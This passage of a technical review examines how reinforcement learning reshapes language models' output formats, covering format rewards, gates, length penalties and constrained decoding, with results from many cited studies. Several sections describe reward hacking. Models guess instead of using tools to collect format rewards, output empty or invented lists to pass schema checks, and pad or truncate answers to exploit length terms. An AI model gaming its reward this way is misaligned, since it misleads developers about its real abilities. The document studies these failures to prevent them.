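|---|---|
| Zero-advantage lock-in | Nearly all groups have zero advantage while the reward is low |
| Spread of control tokens | Stray markers appear in ordinary text, and KL divergence jumps |
| Negative credit on tool calls | Fewer calls run successfully, though the model calls tools as often |
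| Lazy likelihood displacement | Correct attempts become less likely and entropy rises while the reward is still rising |
| Improbable tokens after tool output | Void turns appear and gradients spike |
| Echo Trap | The spread of rewards falls and entropy drops or becomes erratic, followed by gradient spikes |

Entropy is useful only alongside other measures. It rises before the collapse that Deng and colleagues describe, but can fall in the Echo Trap. Hao's model kept writing the same short message, so unlike Dou's, it presumably ended with low entropy. Entropy can also fall gradually as a normal part of successful training.

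The share of groups with zero advantage is also ambiguous. It rises when the answers in a group are all malformed or all correct, so it needs to be read together with the average reward. The policy loss is even less informative. *What Broke & Why* warns that a loss near zero doesn't mean training has converged, because GRPO's advantages are centred on zero even while the model is learning.

Reward is often a late sign of problems. In Deng's experiments, it kept rising for about 60 steps after correct attempts began to become less likely. Counting malformed outputs is simple and would catch many problems sooner, but the monitor should count errors in each part of the format separately. At step 100 of Dou's run, a monitor that checked only whether the model was still reading documents would have reported a success rate of 96%.

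## When training erodes requested formats and when it teaches them

Most changes in format are gradual and leave the answer readable, unlike the abrupt collapse seen in tool use. Reinforcement learning can make a model stop following users' formatting requests, or it can teach the model to stop writing once it has answered. Which of these happens depends largely on whether the format affects the reward.

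### Why an answer-only reward neglects format

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a small mathematics model on copies of a single question about wind pressure on a sail. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. After about 1,400 steps, the model answered that question with long, unintelligible text in several languages, with the correct calculation mixed in. The gibberish did not lower the reward, which depended only on the final answer. On test questions, the model still wrote readable solutions.

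An answer-only reward ignores a user's formatting request in the same way. Suppose that users ask for answers without commas and the model complies half the time. It solves 50% of problems when it complies and 55% when it doesn't. With a weak KL penalty, an ideal policy would give only correct answers, in their original proportions, so compliance would hardly change:

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.50}{0.5\times 0.50+0.5\times 0.55}\approx 48\%.$$

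But a real model can't reliably tell in advance which of its answers will be correct. It can more easily control whether it uses commas. If training changes only that choice, the optimal odds of complying are the original odds multiplied by

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{0.50-0.55}{\beta}\right).$$

With a KL coefficient $\beta$ of 0.01, the model would comply less than 1% of the time. Actual training probably falls between these two extremes, but a small loss of accuracy can clearly put a format at risk.

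Mathematics training prompts often don't request a particular format. The reward then doesn't depend on following format requests, but the updates still change weights that the model uses to follow them on other prompts. The KL penalty gives little protection because it compares the policy with the reference model only on the training prompts.

### What mathematics training did to compliance

*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathIF, a test of how well reasoning models follow formatting requests. It has 420 mathematics problems, from primary school to competition level, each with one to three added constraints. The 15 types of constraint include word limits, required keywords, bans on commas or capital letters, and fixed closing phrases. A program checks each constraint, and the strict score is the share of answers that meet all their constraints,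 whether or not the mathematics is right. The best of 23 models, Qwen3-14B, scored 50.7%.

To find out what training contributes, the researchers trained four base models on ordinary mathematics problems. The models imitated a stronger model's long solutions in SFT and were rewarded for correct answers in GRPO. The table shows strict MathIF scores and, in the last column, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks, all as percentages.

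| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 16.0 | 9.3 | 9.8 | 13.6 |
| SFT | 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 8.1 | 23.1 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 7.9 | 7.6 | 7.1 | 8.6 | 32.8 |
| GRPO | 9.5 | 10.5 | 8.3 | 7.9 | 28.4 |
| GRPO with format reward | 11.0 | 14.5 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 24.8 |

All four models complied less after GRPO, but only one drop was large. Qwen2.5-7B met every constraint on 67 problems before training and on 44 afterwards. The other three models did so on 2, 4 and 8 fewer problems, which could easily be chance. SFT reduced Qwen2.5-7B's compliance more than GRPO did, so the erosion isn't specific to reinforcement learning. These base models followed few requests to begin with, and a model already trained as an assistant might respond differently.

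The format reward added 0.1 when an output contained the markers that separate reasoning from the answer. Although the reward did not depend on the user's constraints, compliance with them recovered in Qwen2.5-7B and rose slightly in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The two mathematics models did not benefit. Separating the reasoning from the answer may make it easier to apply the constraints to the answer alone. However, Qwen2.5-7B also gained less mathematical accuracy with the format reward, so its compliance may have recovered because training changed the model less.

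### Longer reasoning and forgotten requests

Fu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning makes a model lose track of the request, because so much text separates the request from the answer. They trained a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with different limits on output length, giving no reward to outputs that exceeded the limit.

| Output limit in training | Strict MathIF score | Average mathematics accuracy |
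|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.1% | 36.1% |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.0% | 28.7% |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.4% | 36.3% |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.9% | 40.0% |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.3% | 39.8% |

In the 4,000-token run, the model gained about 4 points in mathematics and met all the constraints on only one fewer problem than before. This result fits poorly with the trade-off that Fu and colleagues see between reasoning and following instructions. Doubling the limit to 8,000 tokens lowered compliance without improving accuracy.

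The researchers also tried repeating the constraints at the end of a model's reasoning, just before it answered. Qwen3-32B's strict score rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, which supports their explanation, although the added emphasis may also have contributed. The share of problems the model solved fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

### Solving the problem under constraints

Constraints can also make a model fail at the task itself. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave a model problems it had already solved, adding features of its earlier solutions, such as the method or the number of sentences, as explicit constraints. The earlier solutions already met these constraints, so a model that ignored them should have done just as well as before. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 15% of the factual questions it had answered correctly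 without them.

Among models built on Qwen2.5, those trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics kept solving problems under constraints better than those fine-tuned on long worked solutions. Qi and colleagues call this comparison preliminary. It covers only mathematics, and the models came from different teams with different training data.

On MathIF, adding constraints lowered the accuracy of Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, a model trained with reinforcement learning, only from 52.9% to 51.9%. The accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was fine-tuned on long solutions, fell from 65.2% to 48.6%. But Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B met every constraint on just 13.6% of problems, compared with 26.4% for the DeepSeek model, so it may have stayed accurate partly because it ignored most of the requests. Qi and colleagues also found that models gave more weight to the constraint text in failed solutions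 than in successful ones.

### When training teaches a model to finish its answer

Format can improve quickly when the grading program depends on it. In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct initially scored only 8.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one example, it correctly calculated that a girl had sold 72 hair clips, then began a new user turn, invented a question about functions and answered that too. The grading program required a single answer, so outputs like this broke the evaluation.

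After reinforcement learning on a different set of mathematics problems, the model ended its turn properly and scored 84.0%. A correct answer earned 100 points and a wrong answer in the required box earned 10, so the format alone brought a small reward. Most of the improvement can't have come from learning school mathematics, because the untrained model already solved 95.1% of the problems at least once in 32 tries, and training raised this only to 97.2%. Butt and colleagues note that Qwen's report gives the untrained model a much higher score, and they attribute the difference to their prompt and the format it produced.

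Wang and colleagues tested the role of format directly with their one-question training set. In one run, they rewarded any answer the grading program could read, even if it was wrong. The table shows Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and its average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Method | MATH500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 36.0% | 17.6% |
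| Solved example in the prompt, no training | 59.0% | 25.5% |
| Training for higher entropy, no reward | 63.4% | 25.0% |
| Reward for a readable answer | 65.4% | 29.2% |
| Reward for a correct answer | 72.8% | 35.0% |

Rewarding readable answers produced 80% of the full gain on MATH500 and two thirds of the average gain. The example in the prompt also helped a great deal, without changing the model. A few steps of training that only encouraged more varied output, with no reward, raised the MATH500 score by 27 points. Wang and colleagues suspect that this also worked by fixing the format.

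Before training, only about 60% of the model's outputs contained a boxed answer. When another language model graded the outputs and accepted correct answers outside the box, the score hardly changed (35.8% instead of 36.0%). Few of the outputs without a box can therefore have contained a correct answer. Rewarding a readable answer probably taught the model not only to box its answers but also to finish solutions that it would otherwise have abandoned or lost track of.

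### Whether better scores mean better reasoning

A large rise in a mathematics score is weak evidence of better reasoning if the model was answering in the wrong format before training. Researchers should compare it with the rise from a reward for readable answers alone, or at least with the score that a good prompt produces. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adding a solved example to the prompt raised the MATH500 score from 51.0% to 75.4%, and training on that example raised it to 79.2%. Training therefore gained about 4 points over the better prompt, compared with about 28 over the untrained model without the example.

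The starting model also matters. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct had already been post-trained and scored 73.4% on MATH500. Training on the same question raised its score only to 74.6%, and training on 1,209 questions instead raised it to 75.6%. Little was left to gain once the model could reliably present its answers, although it may also have had less mathematics left to learn.

Formatting doesn't explain all of the improvement, however. After 60 steps of training on the single question, 97.4% of the model's outputs contained a boxed answer, and it scored 69.8% on MATH500. By step 1,860, a slightly smaller share of outputs did, but the score had risen to 74.0%. Rewarding correctness also worked better than rewarding format, even though both produced similar shares of boxed answers.

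*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an account of how Amazon researchers trained a model with 106 billion parameters, gives clearer evidence of a gain beyond format. When reinforcement learning on programming began, 98% to 100% of the model's programs were already in the required code block. Its success rate on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, still rose from 68.6% to 75.9%. The chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeded rose less, from 85.1% to 87.4%. Much of the gain thus came from more reliably solving problems the model could already solve sometimes, which is useful but different from learning to solve new ones.

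### How one format takes over

Pretraining usually exposes a model to several formats that could all earn the reward. In Zhao and colleagues' *Echo Chamber* experiments, the pretraining mixture combined general mathematics text with three sets of solved problems:

- TinyGSM has solutions written as short Python functions.
- OpenMathInstruct1 has solutions that include code between special tags.
- OpenMathInstruct2 has solutions in ordinary language.

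TinyGSM's code style became dominant in the 150-million-parameter model, but a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on the same mixture moved towards ordinary language. A plausible reason is that code leaves the arithmetic to a computer, which helps a small model most because a larger one can do more of the arithmetic itself. Model size can therefore change which format dominates, even when the data and the reward stay the same.

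The calculation for the comma request also explains why one style takes over so completely. If a model can vary its style but can't predict which solutions will be correct, it gets the highest average reward by always using its most accurate style. With a KL coefficient of 0.001, a lead of one percentage point in accuracy multiplies a style's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. With a coefficient of 0.01, the same lead multiplies them by 2.7, which fits the finding that the larger coefficient preserved some prose solutions.

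Training doesn't always favor the most accurate style, because the policy learns only from the answers it writes, and a style it rarely uses has few chances to be rewarded. This could explain why a less accurate code style became dominant when Zhao and colleagues doubled its share of the pretraining data.

After narrowing like this, a model may do worse than before when a user asks for a style it has dropped, though the *Echo Chamber* experiments didn't include such requests. The narrowing can still look like better formatting because the answers become more uniform and easier to parse.

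### Answers that depend on a template

Chat models can also depend on a narrow set of formats, as Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) found in *One Token Away from Collapse*. They asked seven instruction-tuned models 40 questions that called for detailed answers, with and without a restriction such as a ban on commas, bullet points or the word "the". GPT-4o compared the restricted and unrestricted answers and scored how thoroughly each covered its subject. The restrictions lowered the average score by 17% to 48%, depending on the model.

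The missing text included factual claims as well as padding. The researchers listed the claims in a sample of unrestricted answers and found only about half of them in the restricted versions. Ten human evaluators, who didn't know which answers were restricted, found losses of similar size in the three models they judged.

Banning the word "the" lowered the scores of the three main models by 20% to 51%. Such a ban shouldn't affect how much a model explains, whereas a ban on bullet points might reasonably lead to a simpler answer. Telling one Qwen model to skip opening pleasantries such as "Certainly!" cut its average answer from 448 words to 113. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning ties a model's helpfulness to familiar templates, so blocking a common word or opening also blocks the detailed answer that usually follows.

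Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, models answered freely and then rewrote their answers under the restriction. A Llama model kept 96% of the original length this way, compared with 49% when it had to follow the restriction from the start. But the rewriting prompt also asked for a comprehensive answer, so some of the recovery may come from that instruction.

The second experiment compared three of the tuned models with their base versions. Under the same restrictions, the base models' scores changed by −11%, −8% and +7%. But the base models' scores had less room to fall, because their unrestricted answers scored only about 6 out of 10, compared with 8 or 9 for the tuned models. Under restrictions, the tuned Llama and Mistral models still scored higher than their base versions, and only the tuned Qwen model scored lower.

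The comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the dependence, since instruction tuning usually combines supervised fine-tuning with some form of preference training, and either could teach a standard way of answering. A compliance score alone also wouldn't reveal the problem, because an answer can comply perfectly with a request and still leave out half of what the user needed.

### What happens when compliance earns the reward

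In *Rufus-Air*, one stage of reinforcement learning trained the model directly to follow instructions. About 14,000 prompts had two to six constraints each, such as an exact number of paragraphs, a word limit for each paragraph and a word that must appear exactly once. Another 13,000 examples were conversations in which the model had to remember earlier instructions, including some the user had since revised. A program checked the requirements it could, and a language model judged the rest. The model earned a reward only if its answer met every requirement.

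The first four tests in the table measure instruction following, and GPQA measures scientific knowledge and reasoning.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| IFBench | 63.8% | 77.8% |
| Multi-challenge | 31.1% | 55.8% |
| AdvancedIF | 45.5% | 62.9% |
| GPQA | 67.9% | 71.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 87.6% | 86.4% |

The model followed instructions much better with no clear loss of reasoning. Its AIME score fell by less than one question out of 30, and repeated runs of an earlier version of the model had differed by more than that. Chang and colleagues report larger improvements when this stage followed reinforcement learning on reasoning than when it directly followed supervised fine-tuning, especially on complex instructions. Being able to think through a request before answering seems to help a model comply with it.

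The final answers also became shorter, probably because extra text can break a constraint. When the researchers also rewarded optional content, with about ten criteria per prompt, the model wrote long, redundant answers that covered as many criteria as possible.

The earlier stages of reinforcement learning, on reasoning and programming, hadn't rewarded compliance with such requests, but there is no sign of erosion in the scores. IFEval rose from 88.3% after supervised fine-tuning to 90.5% before the instruction-following stage, and IFBench rose from 57.8% to 63.8%, even though the reasoning stage used no KL penalty. Unlike the base models in Fu and colleagues' experiments, the model had already been trained on about 9 million varied examples, which may have made its behavior more robust. Most of the improvement also lasted through four later stages of training, and the finished model scored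 95.4% on IFEval and 76.9% on IFBench.

A much smaller model can also improve at following instructions without losing its reasoning ability. In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) trained a distilled 7-billion-parameter model on a mixture of constrained requests, mathematics and science. Its IFEval score rose from 61.7% to 71.7%. Its average on six tests of reasoning and knowledge stayed at 52.0%, although its AIME 2025 score fell from 38.7% to 36.0% and its score on a logic test rose.

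The most important condition is whether the reward depends on the format. Reinforcement learning reliably teaches a format when the model sometimes produces it and gets a higher reward for doing so. When the format doesn't affect the reward, the outcome depends more on how well the model has already learned the format, whether training includes similar requests, and how long the reasoning becomes. Formats that make correct answers harder to reach are most at risk, because a reward for correctness favours dropping them.

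## Format rewards and other ways to keep the required structure

The obvious way to guard against format collapse is to reward well-formed output, and many training recipes do this. Format rewards have kept some runs stable but helped ruin others, and in one case led a model to stop using its tools. The outcome depends heavily on how developers combine the format reward with the reward for a correct answer.

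### Added rewards, gates and correctness alone

Let $C$ be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let $F$ be 1 if the output is well formed and 0 if it isn't. The simplest design adds the two:

$$R = C + \lambda F,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the format is worth. *SpaceTools* (2025), on models that use tools to reason about space, gives this formula with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Its format score is 1 only if a block of reasoning comes directly before every tool call and before the final answer. The researchers explored this score but left it out of their final training.

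A format gate multiplies the two instead:

$$R = C \times F.$$

*What Broke & Why* describes a model that earned format rewards while getting its problems wrong. It recommends rewarding well-formed output only when the answer is also correct.

Developers can also leave out the format term and use $R = C$. The grading program still has to find the answer, so a correctness reward is already a gate on whatever format the program needs. *MEM1* (Zhou, Qu et al., 2025), for example, gave a score of 0 to any answer with mismatched tags. An explicit gate only makes a difference if it checks something the grading program doesn't need, such as whether the model reasoned before it answered.

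In GRPO, subtracting 1 point from the reward for malformed output has the same effect as adding 1 point for well-formed output. If $C$ is the correctness reward and $F$ is 1 for well-formed output and 0 otherwise, the penalized reward is $C - (1 - F) = C + F - 1$, and the constant disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average.

Some recipes combine the designs. In *Magistral* (2025), output that breaks the format scores 0 and is not graded further. Well-formed output earns 0.1 and is then graded, so the reward is $F \times (0.1 + \text{the reward for correctness})$, where $F$ is 1 if the output follows the format and 0 otherwise. The format requires exactly one pair of reasoning tags, with the opening tag at the very start, and a boxed answer for mathematics or a marked code block for programming.

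### When guessing pays better than using a tool

A hypothetical example shows how adding a format reward can go wrong. Suppose a model can either guess without a tool or use one before answering. Its guesses are always well formed and are right 25% of the time. When it uses the tool, its output is well formed 60% of the time, and half of the well-formed outputs are right. The rewards for correct format and for a right answer are each worth 1.

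| Strategy | Well formed | Correct | Added reward | Format gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 100% | 25% | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Use the tool | 60% | 30% | 0.90 | 0.30 |

The added reward favours guessing, although the tool produces more correct answers. The gate reverses the order. So does a smaller format reward: the tool comes out ahead if

$$0.30 + 0.6\lambda > 0.25 + \lambda,$$

or $\lambda < 0.125$. The problem would also disappear if the model became better at calling the tool. At 90% well formed, with half of those outputs right, the tool would earn 1.35 even with $\lambda = 1$. But a model that has learned to guess gets no practice with the tool.

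In *FrameThinker*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long videos. The model first sees a few widely spaced frames. Before answering, it can request more frames from one part of the video or look up which frame matches a given time. When the format reward was about as large as the accuracy reward, the model quickly began to use these actions less. The researchers explain that answering immediately, even with a random guess, reliably earned the format reward, while an action risked a format error and a reward of zero.

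They dropped the format reward. An invalid action already ended the attempt, so the model lost any chance of the accuracy reward.

Directly rewarding the actions caused a different problem. With a bonus for any action, the model sometimes called the same one in a loop, and its reasoning turned into repetitive text. Restricting the bonus to attempts with a correct final answer prevented this collapse. However, a bonus for every extra turn made training collapse even when only correct attempts could earn it. A correct answer then earned a larger reward the more turns the model took, so making a bonus depend on correctness doesn't always prevent collapse.

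He et al. added another check, which uses a set of rules to test whether each action fits the reasoning before it. If the reasoning selects one part of the video but the action requests another, for instance, the whole reward becomes zero. This check also improved accuracy.

*FrameMind* (2025) kept a 1-point format penalty on a similar task but balanced it with a reward for using tools. The reward was small for trying a tool and larger if the answer was right. In the invented example, such a bonus would have to average more than 0.35 per attempt to outweigh the tool's disadvantage.

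### Faster learning, worse results

Zhou and colleagues compared training with and without a format penalty. They used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter base model to answer pairs of questions by searching Wikipedia, while keeping only a running summary of what it had found. One version based the reward only on correct answers, while the other also ended the turn and deducted 1 point when the model made a tag error.

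The penalised model learned faster but ended up worse. It answered an average of 0.466 out of two questions exactly right, compared with 0.709 for the model trained on correctness alone. It also wrote less. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the penalty taught the model correct syntax quickly but discouraged it from trying better ways to search and summarise.

At first, only about 55% of the actions taken by the model trained on correctness alone were valid. Around step 150, it too began to search much less while its reward kept rising, perhaps because fewer searches meant fewer chances to break the format. After step 200, it searched more again and its reward rose faster. A penalty for format errors probably makes this recovery harder, since each extra search then risks losing a point as well as the answer.

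Learning is faster with an added format reward because the model gets feedback far more often, though nearly all of it is about format. For example, if an untrained model's output is well formed 20% of the time and correct in 5% of those cases, only 1% of its attempts earn a reward under a gate. About 8% of groups of eight then contain a success that GRPO can learn from. With an added format reward, about 83% of groups contain both well-formed and malformed attempts, which GRPO can also learn from.

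### Where added rewards work well

Added format rewards did much better in *PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Most training runs use a single prompt template, but this method mixes 13 or 35. Some specify tags around the reasoning and the answer, some specify a separate block where the model checks its work, and others leave the style free. Each template has its own format score between 0 and 1, which the method adds to a score of 0 or 1 for correctness. A template with four required tags typically gives a quarter of a point for each, whatever their order.

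When the researchers removed the format scores, a 1.5-billion-parameter model ignored most of the templates' instructions and wrote in its usual free style. Its accuracy was lower throughout training, which collapsed after about 1,500 steps, whereas the model trained with the scores kept improving for more than 2,000 steps. The scores may have helped by making the model vary its format, which it otherwise had no reason to do, rather than by making its output tidier.

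According to Lu and colleagues, simple added rewards often work best, and more complicated rules can reduce accuracy. They offer this as practical advice, not as the result of a controlled comparison.

Their results needn't conflict with those for videos and search. Putting a mathematics solution inside tags takes a few tokens and probably doesn't make the solution less accurate, so a model can earn both rewards at once. In search and video tasks, each extra action gives the model another chance to make a format error, so the added format reward favours the strategy with the fewest steps, whether or not it is the most accurate. For the same reason, *Ring-Zero* could give format and accuracy equal weight in mathematics without the risk that its model would abandon a tool.

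### When a format reward is redundant

In *InftyThink+*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) consider a format reward largely redundant for their method. Their model reasons in rounds, and after each round it writes a summary that replaces the earlier reasoning. If its output breaks the format, the attempt ends, and the model can't receive the reward for a correct answer. The model also learns the format through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning begins.

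The argument is reasonable, but Yan and colleagues don't support it with an experiment, and it assumes that the fine-tuning worked. If the model in the invented example could already call its tool correctly 95% of the time, with half of those outputs right, using the tool would earn more under both the added reward (1.43 against 1.25) and the gate (0.48 against 0.25). The choice of design would then matter little. Fine-tuning doesn't always get a model that far. He and colleagues also taught their model its actions first, with 2,392 examples, but an added format reward still discouraged the model from using those actions.

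Format rewards are more necessary when the rest of the reward doesn't depend on the structure. For example, an accuracy reward alone doesn't encourage a model to report its confidence in a readable form. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to state how confident it was in its answers. When the researchers removed either of its two format rewards, the model produced malformed output with few valid confidence scores.

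A reasoning step can disappear in the same way. *Think Twice* (2025) describes a reward model that reasons about two answers before choosing between them. Without format checks, it learned to skip the reasoning and give only its choice. Of the designs tested, a simple reward for the right choice in a required format worked best. An explicit format check does more here than a correctness reward, because the grading program could read the choice without the reasoning.

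### How large the reward should be

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a much larger format reward in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They also trained models to give an answer and a confidence value, and in most of their designs the reward for the answer was at most 1. They set the format reward at 5 for Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, to reduce the risk of collapse, and at 0.1 or 0.5 for Qwen3-4B.

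The value may be large partly because Tan and colleagues didn't divide advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards, as ordinary GRPO does. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong and four are well formed. With the division, the well-formed answers get an advantage of +1 and the malformed ones −1, whether the format reward is 0.1 or 5. Without it, the advantages are ±0.05 for a reward of 0.1 and ±2.5 for a reward of 5. A small format reward therefore has much less influence in their training than it would in ordinary GRPO.

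This also means that a small format reward isn't necessarily harmless in ordinary GRPO. When every answer in a group is wrong, even a reward of 0.01 has its full effect and favours the safest format. On hard problems, where most groups fail, this could discourage tool use.

Gemma's task didn't require risky tool calls, so a large format reward could do less harm. But Tan and colleagues didn't report comparing different reward sizes on the same model, and they used a different algorithm for Gemma to make its training more stable, so their results are weak evidence that a reward of 5 was necessary. Qwen3-4B, with the smaller reward, often produced invalid output on one set of mathematics problems, which distorted its accuracy and confidence values.

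A large penalty can also fail completely, as it did in Dou's document-reading run.

### Strict and loose rules

Developers also have to decide what counts as well formed. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) tested a strict rule on base models, which had not been fine-tuned to follow the format. Any response that broke the rule, for example by leaving the final answer outside a box, scored −1. Llama 3.1 8B's responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and the model eventually collapsed. A more lenient version rewarded correct answers in any format.

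The strict rule penalized many good attempts. If a wrong answer in a box scores 0, it scores higher than a correct answer outside the box. For a model that often solves problems but seldom uses boxes, this rewards using a box more than solving the problem at the start of training. The researchers recommend giving the model as much freedom as possible while making sure a program can verify its answers.

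A loose format rule can also fail. *Ring-Zero* compared two rules on a 104-billion-parameter model. The loose rule required only a pair of tags around the reasoning, which let the model add endless garbled text after its answer. The strict rule also required tags around the answer, and the model learned to stop properly.

Lu and colleagues tried to prevent the same kind of trailing text in one of their templates. They gave no format reward if more than 70 characters, or about a dozen words, followed the boxed answer, but this rule led to early collapse and much lower accuracy.

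The difference may arise because the model can learn to write a closing tag like any other token, whereas a limit of 70 characters gives it nothing specific to write. The limit also penalises an ordinary closing sentence that runs slightly over. And because the rule measured from the last box in the output, a rambling model could satisfy it by adding another box at the end. None of this is certain, because the two models differ so much in size.

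### Stopping and masking bad attempts

Some safeguards change which text the model learns from and leave the reward unchanged. *DualSQL* combines format checks with a rollout cutoff and loss masking to train database agents. A cutoff ends an attempt early, which keeps an endless loop from filling the training data with repeated text. Masking leaves selected tokens out of the update.

Masking is also useful when nothing has gone wrong. Zhou and colleagues masked the search results in each attempt, so their model learned only from tokens it had written. SimpleTIR goes further and leaves out any attempt that contains a void turn.

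A low score discourages the correct tool calls in an attempt as well as the format errors. Leaving the attempt out avoids this, but it also gives the model no direct signal that the format was wrong. The model has to learn the format from its successful attempts, so leaving out the others works only if there are enough successes. Where successes are rare, the interleaved fine-tuning in Hao's study and the per-turn rewards in Dou's provide other feedback.

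### Training for valid structured output

Software often needs a model's output in a data format such as JSON, arranged according to a schema that specifies the fields and the type of value each one takes. Methods such as ReFF and schema reinforcement learning have a program check the output and use the result as a training reward. The check doesn't require anyone to write correct answers, but an output can pass it without being useful.

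Suppose a model has to list every person mentioned in an article. Its full lists are valid 70% of the time, while an empty list is always valid. A reward of 1 for validity favours the empty list by 0.3 points. If training changes only the choice between the two, a KL coefficient of 0.1 allows the odds of an empty list to grow by a factor of

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{1-0.7}{0.1}\right) = e^{3} \approx 20.$$

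A model that originally wrote an empty list 1% of the time would then write one about 17% of the time. With a coefficient of 0.01, it would almost always write an empty list. A schema could require at least one name, but the model could satisfy it by inventing one.

Checking the content as well removes most of this incentive, but it again requires correct answers or a reliable judge. Partial credit for each correct name would also help, because the model would then get a higher reward for a longer list. If a model's content is already good and its only errors are in syntax, rewarding validity may be enough, provided the KL penalty is strong enough to keep the content from changing.

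### Enforcing the format as the model writes

Developers can also enforce a format without any training. In constrained decoding, a program works out which tokens could come next in valid output. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest:

$$\tilde{\pi}(v\mid x,y_{<t})=\frac{\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\mathbb{1}[v\in A_t]}{\sum_{u\in A_t}\pi(u\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where $A_t$ is the set of allowed tokens at position $t$. If the model finishes its output, the result is certain to match the format.

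The content can still suffer, because the program checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how likely the model is to write one. Suppose a model begins with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time, both allowed. Its output would be valid only 1% of the time after A, but always after B. Without constraints, only about 8% of the model's valid outputs would begin with A. Constrained decoding begins with A 90% of the time and then forces the model into a continuation it would rarely have written.

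Sampling complete answers until one is valid avoids this distortion but takes more compute. It takes about 1.1 attempts on average if the model's output is valid 90% of the time, and about 100 if it is valid 1% of the time.

Constrained decoding can even fail to keep the required structure, which is its main purpose. Tan and colleagues found that format enforcers increased Gemma's rate of invalid output. One possible reason is that a model forced away from its usual wording may keep writing until it reaches the length limit, which leaves the structure unfinished.

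For a model that calls tools, the program can wait to apply the constraint until the model writes the opening marker of a call. This would have prevented the empty calls in Hao's experiment, because the model couldn't have ended its message without naming a tool. The constraint would have repaired the syntax, but the model had no good reason to make the call and might have named a tool at random.

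If a format constraint applies from the first token and the schema has no place for reasoning, the model has to answer without working through the problem. Instead, it can reason freely first, with the format applied in a second step or only to the final part of the output. A rewriting experiment by Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues suggests that the order matters, since a Llama model's answers stayed much longer when the restriction was applied afterwards.

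The second step takes extra time and tokens, and the model can make mistakes when it copies its answer into the new format. Both problems should be small for a short answer at the end of a long solution. An agent benefits less from this approach because it needs valid tool calls throughout its work and can't leave all the formatting until the end.

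## Penalties and corrected rewards that limit length

A program can check whether a tool call is valid, but it can't easily check whether an answer is too long, because the right length depends on the question. The two main ways to limit length are to penalize the policy for the tokens it writes and to correct a reward model that overvalues length. A penalty works with any kind of reward, while correcting the reward model helps only where one supplies the score.

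### Why a fixed price per token fails

The simplest penalty subtracts the same amount for every token:

$$R'(y) = R(y) - \lambda|y|.$$

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and the penalty per token $\lambda$ is 0.001. A correct answer of 2,000 tokens scores −1, while a wrong answer of 200 tokens scores −0.2, so training favours the wrong one. With this penalty, a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one only if it is less than 1,000 tokens longer.

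A length penalty of 0.0001 restores the right order, with scores of 0.8 and −0.02, but it doesn't solve the problem in GRPO. When every answer in a group is wrong, their scores differ only by length. As with a small format reward, normalisation gives those differences full weight, so GRPO reinforces the shortest wrong answers. On hard problems, where many groups contain no correct answer, the model learns to end its attempts early.

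When a length penalty is added to the reward, a policy can make up for a poor answer by making it short. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) call this a compensatory effect in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. At every penalty strength they tried, outputs shrank rapidly and task performance fell. Training also collapsed when they used the penalty from Kimi k1.5, a 2025 reasoning model. That penalty gives wrong answers no bonus for being short but still lowers their reward for being long. An early length penalty from Singhal and colleagues had made training fail on two of their three datasets.

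*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) explains why length alone is a poor target for a model that suggests search queries. Some outputs are short because the request is easy, and others because the model ignored the input and suggested something popular. Extra length can be padding or a reasoning step that the task needed. Under a fixed penalty on length, the model eventually dropped its reasoning, and its queries were no longer related to the input.

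Rewarding length can fail just as badly. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026), a model stopped reasoning after about 70 training steps with GRPO and guessed instead. When the researchers added a reward that grew with length, the model wrote repetitive nonsense until it reached the maximum length, and its accuracy collapsed. They then gave the bonus only for correct answers.

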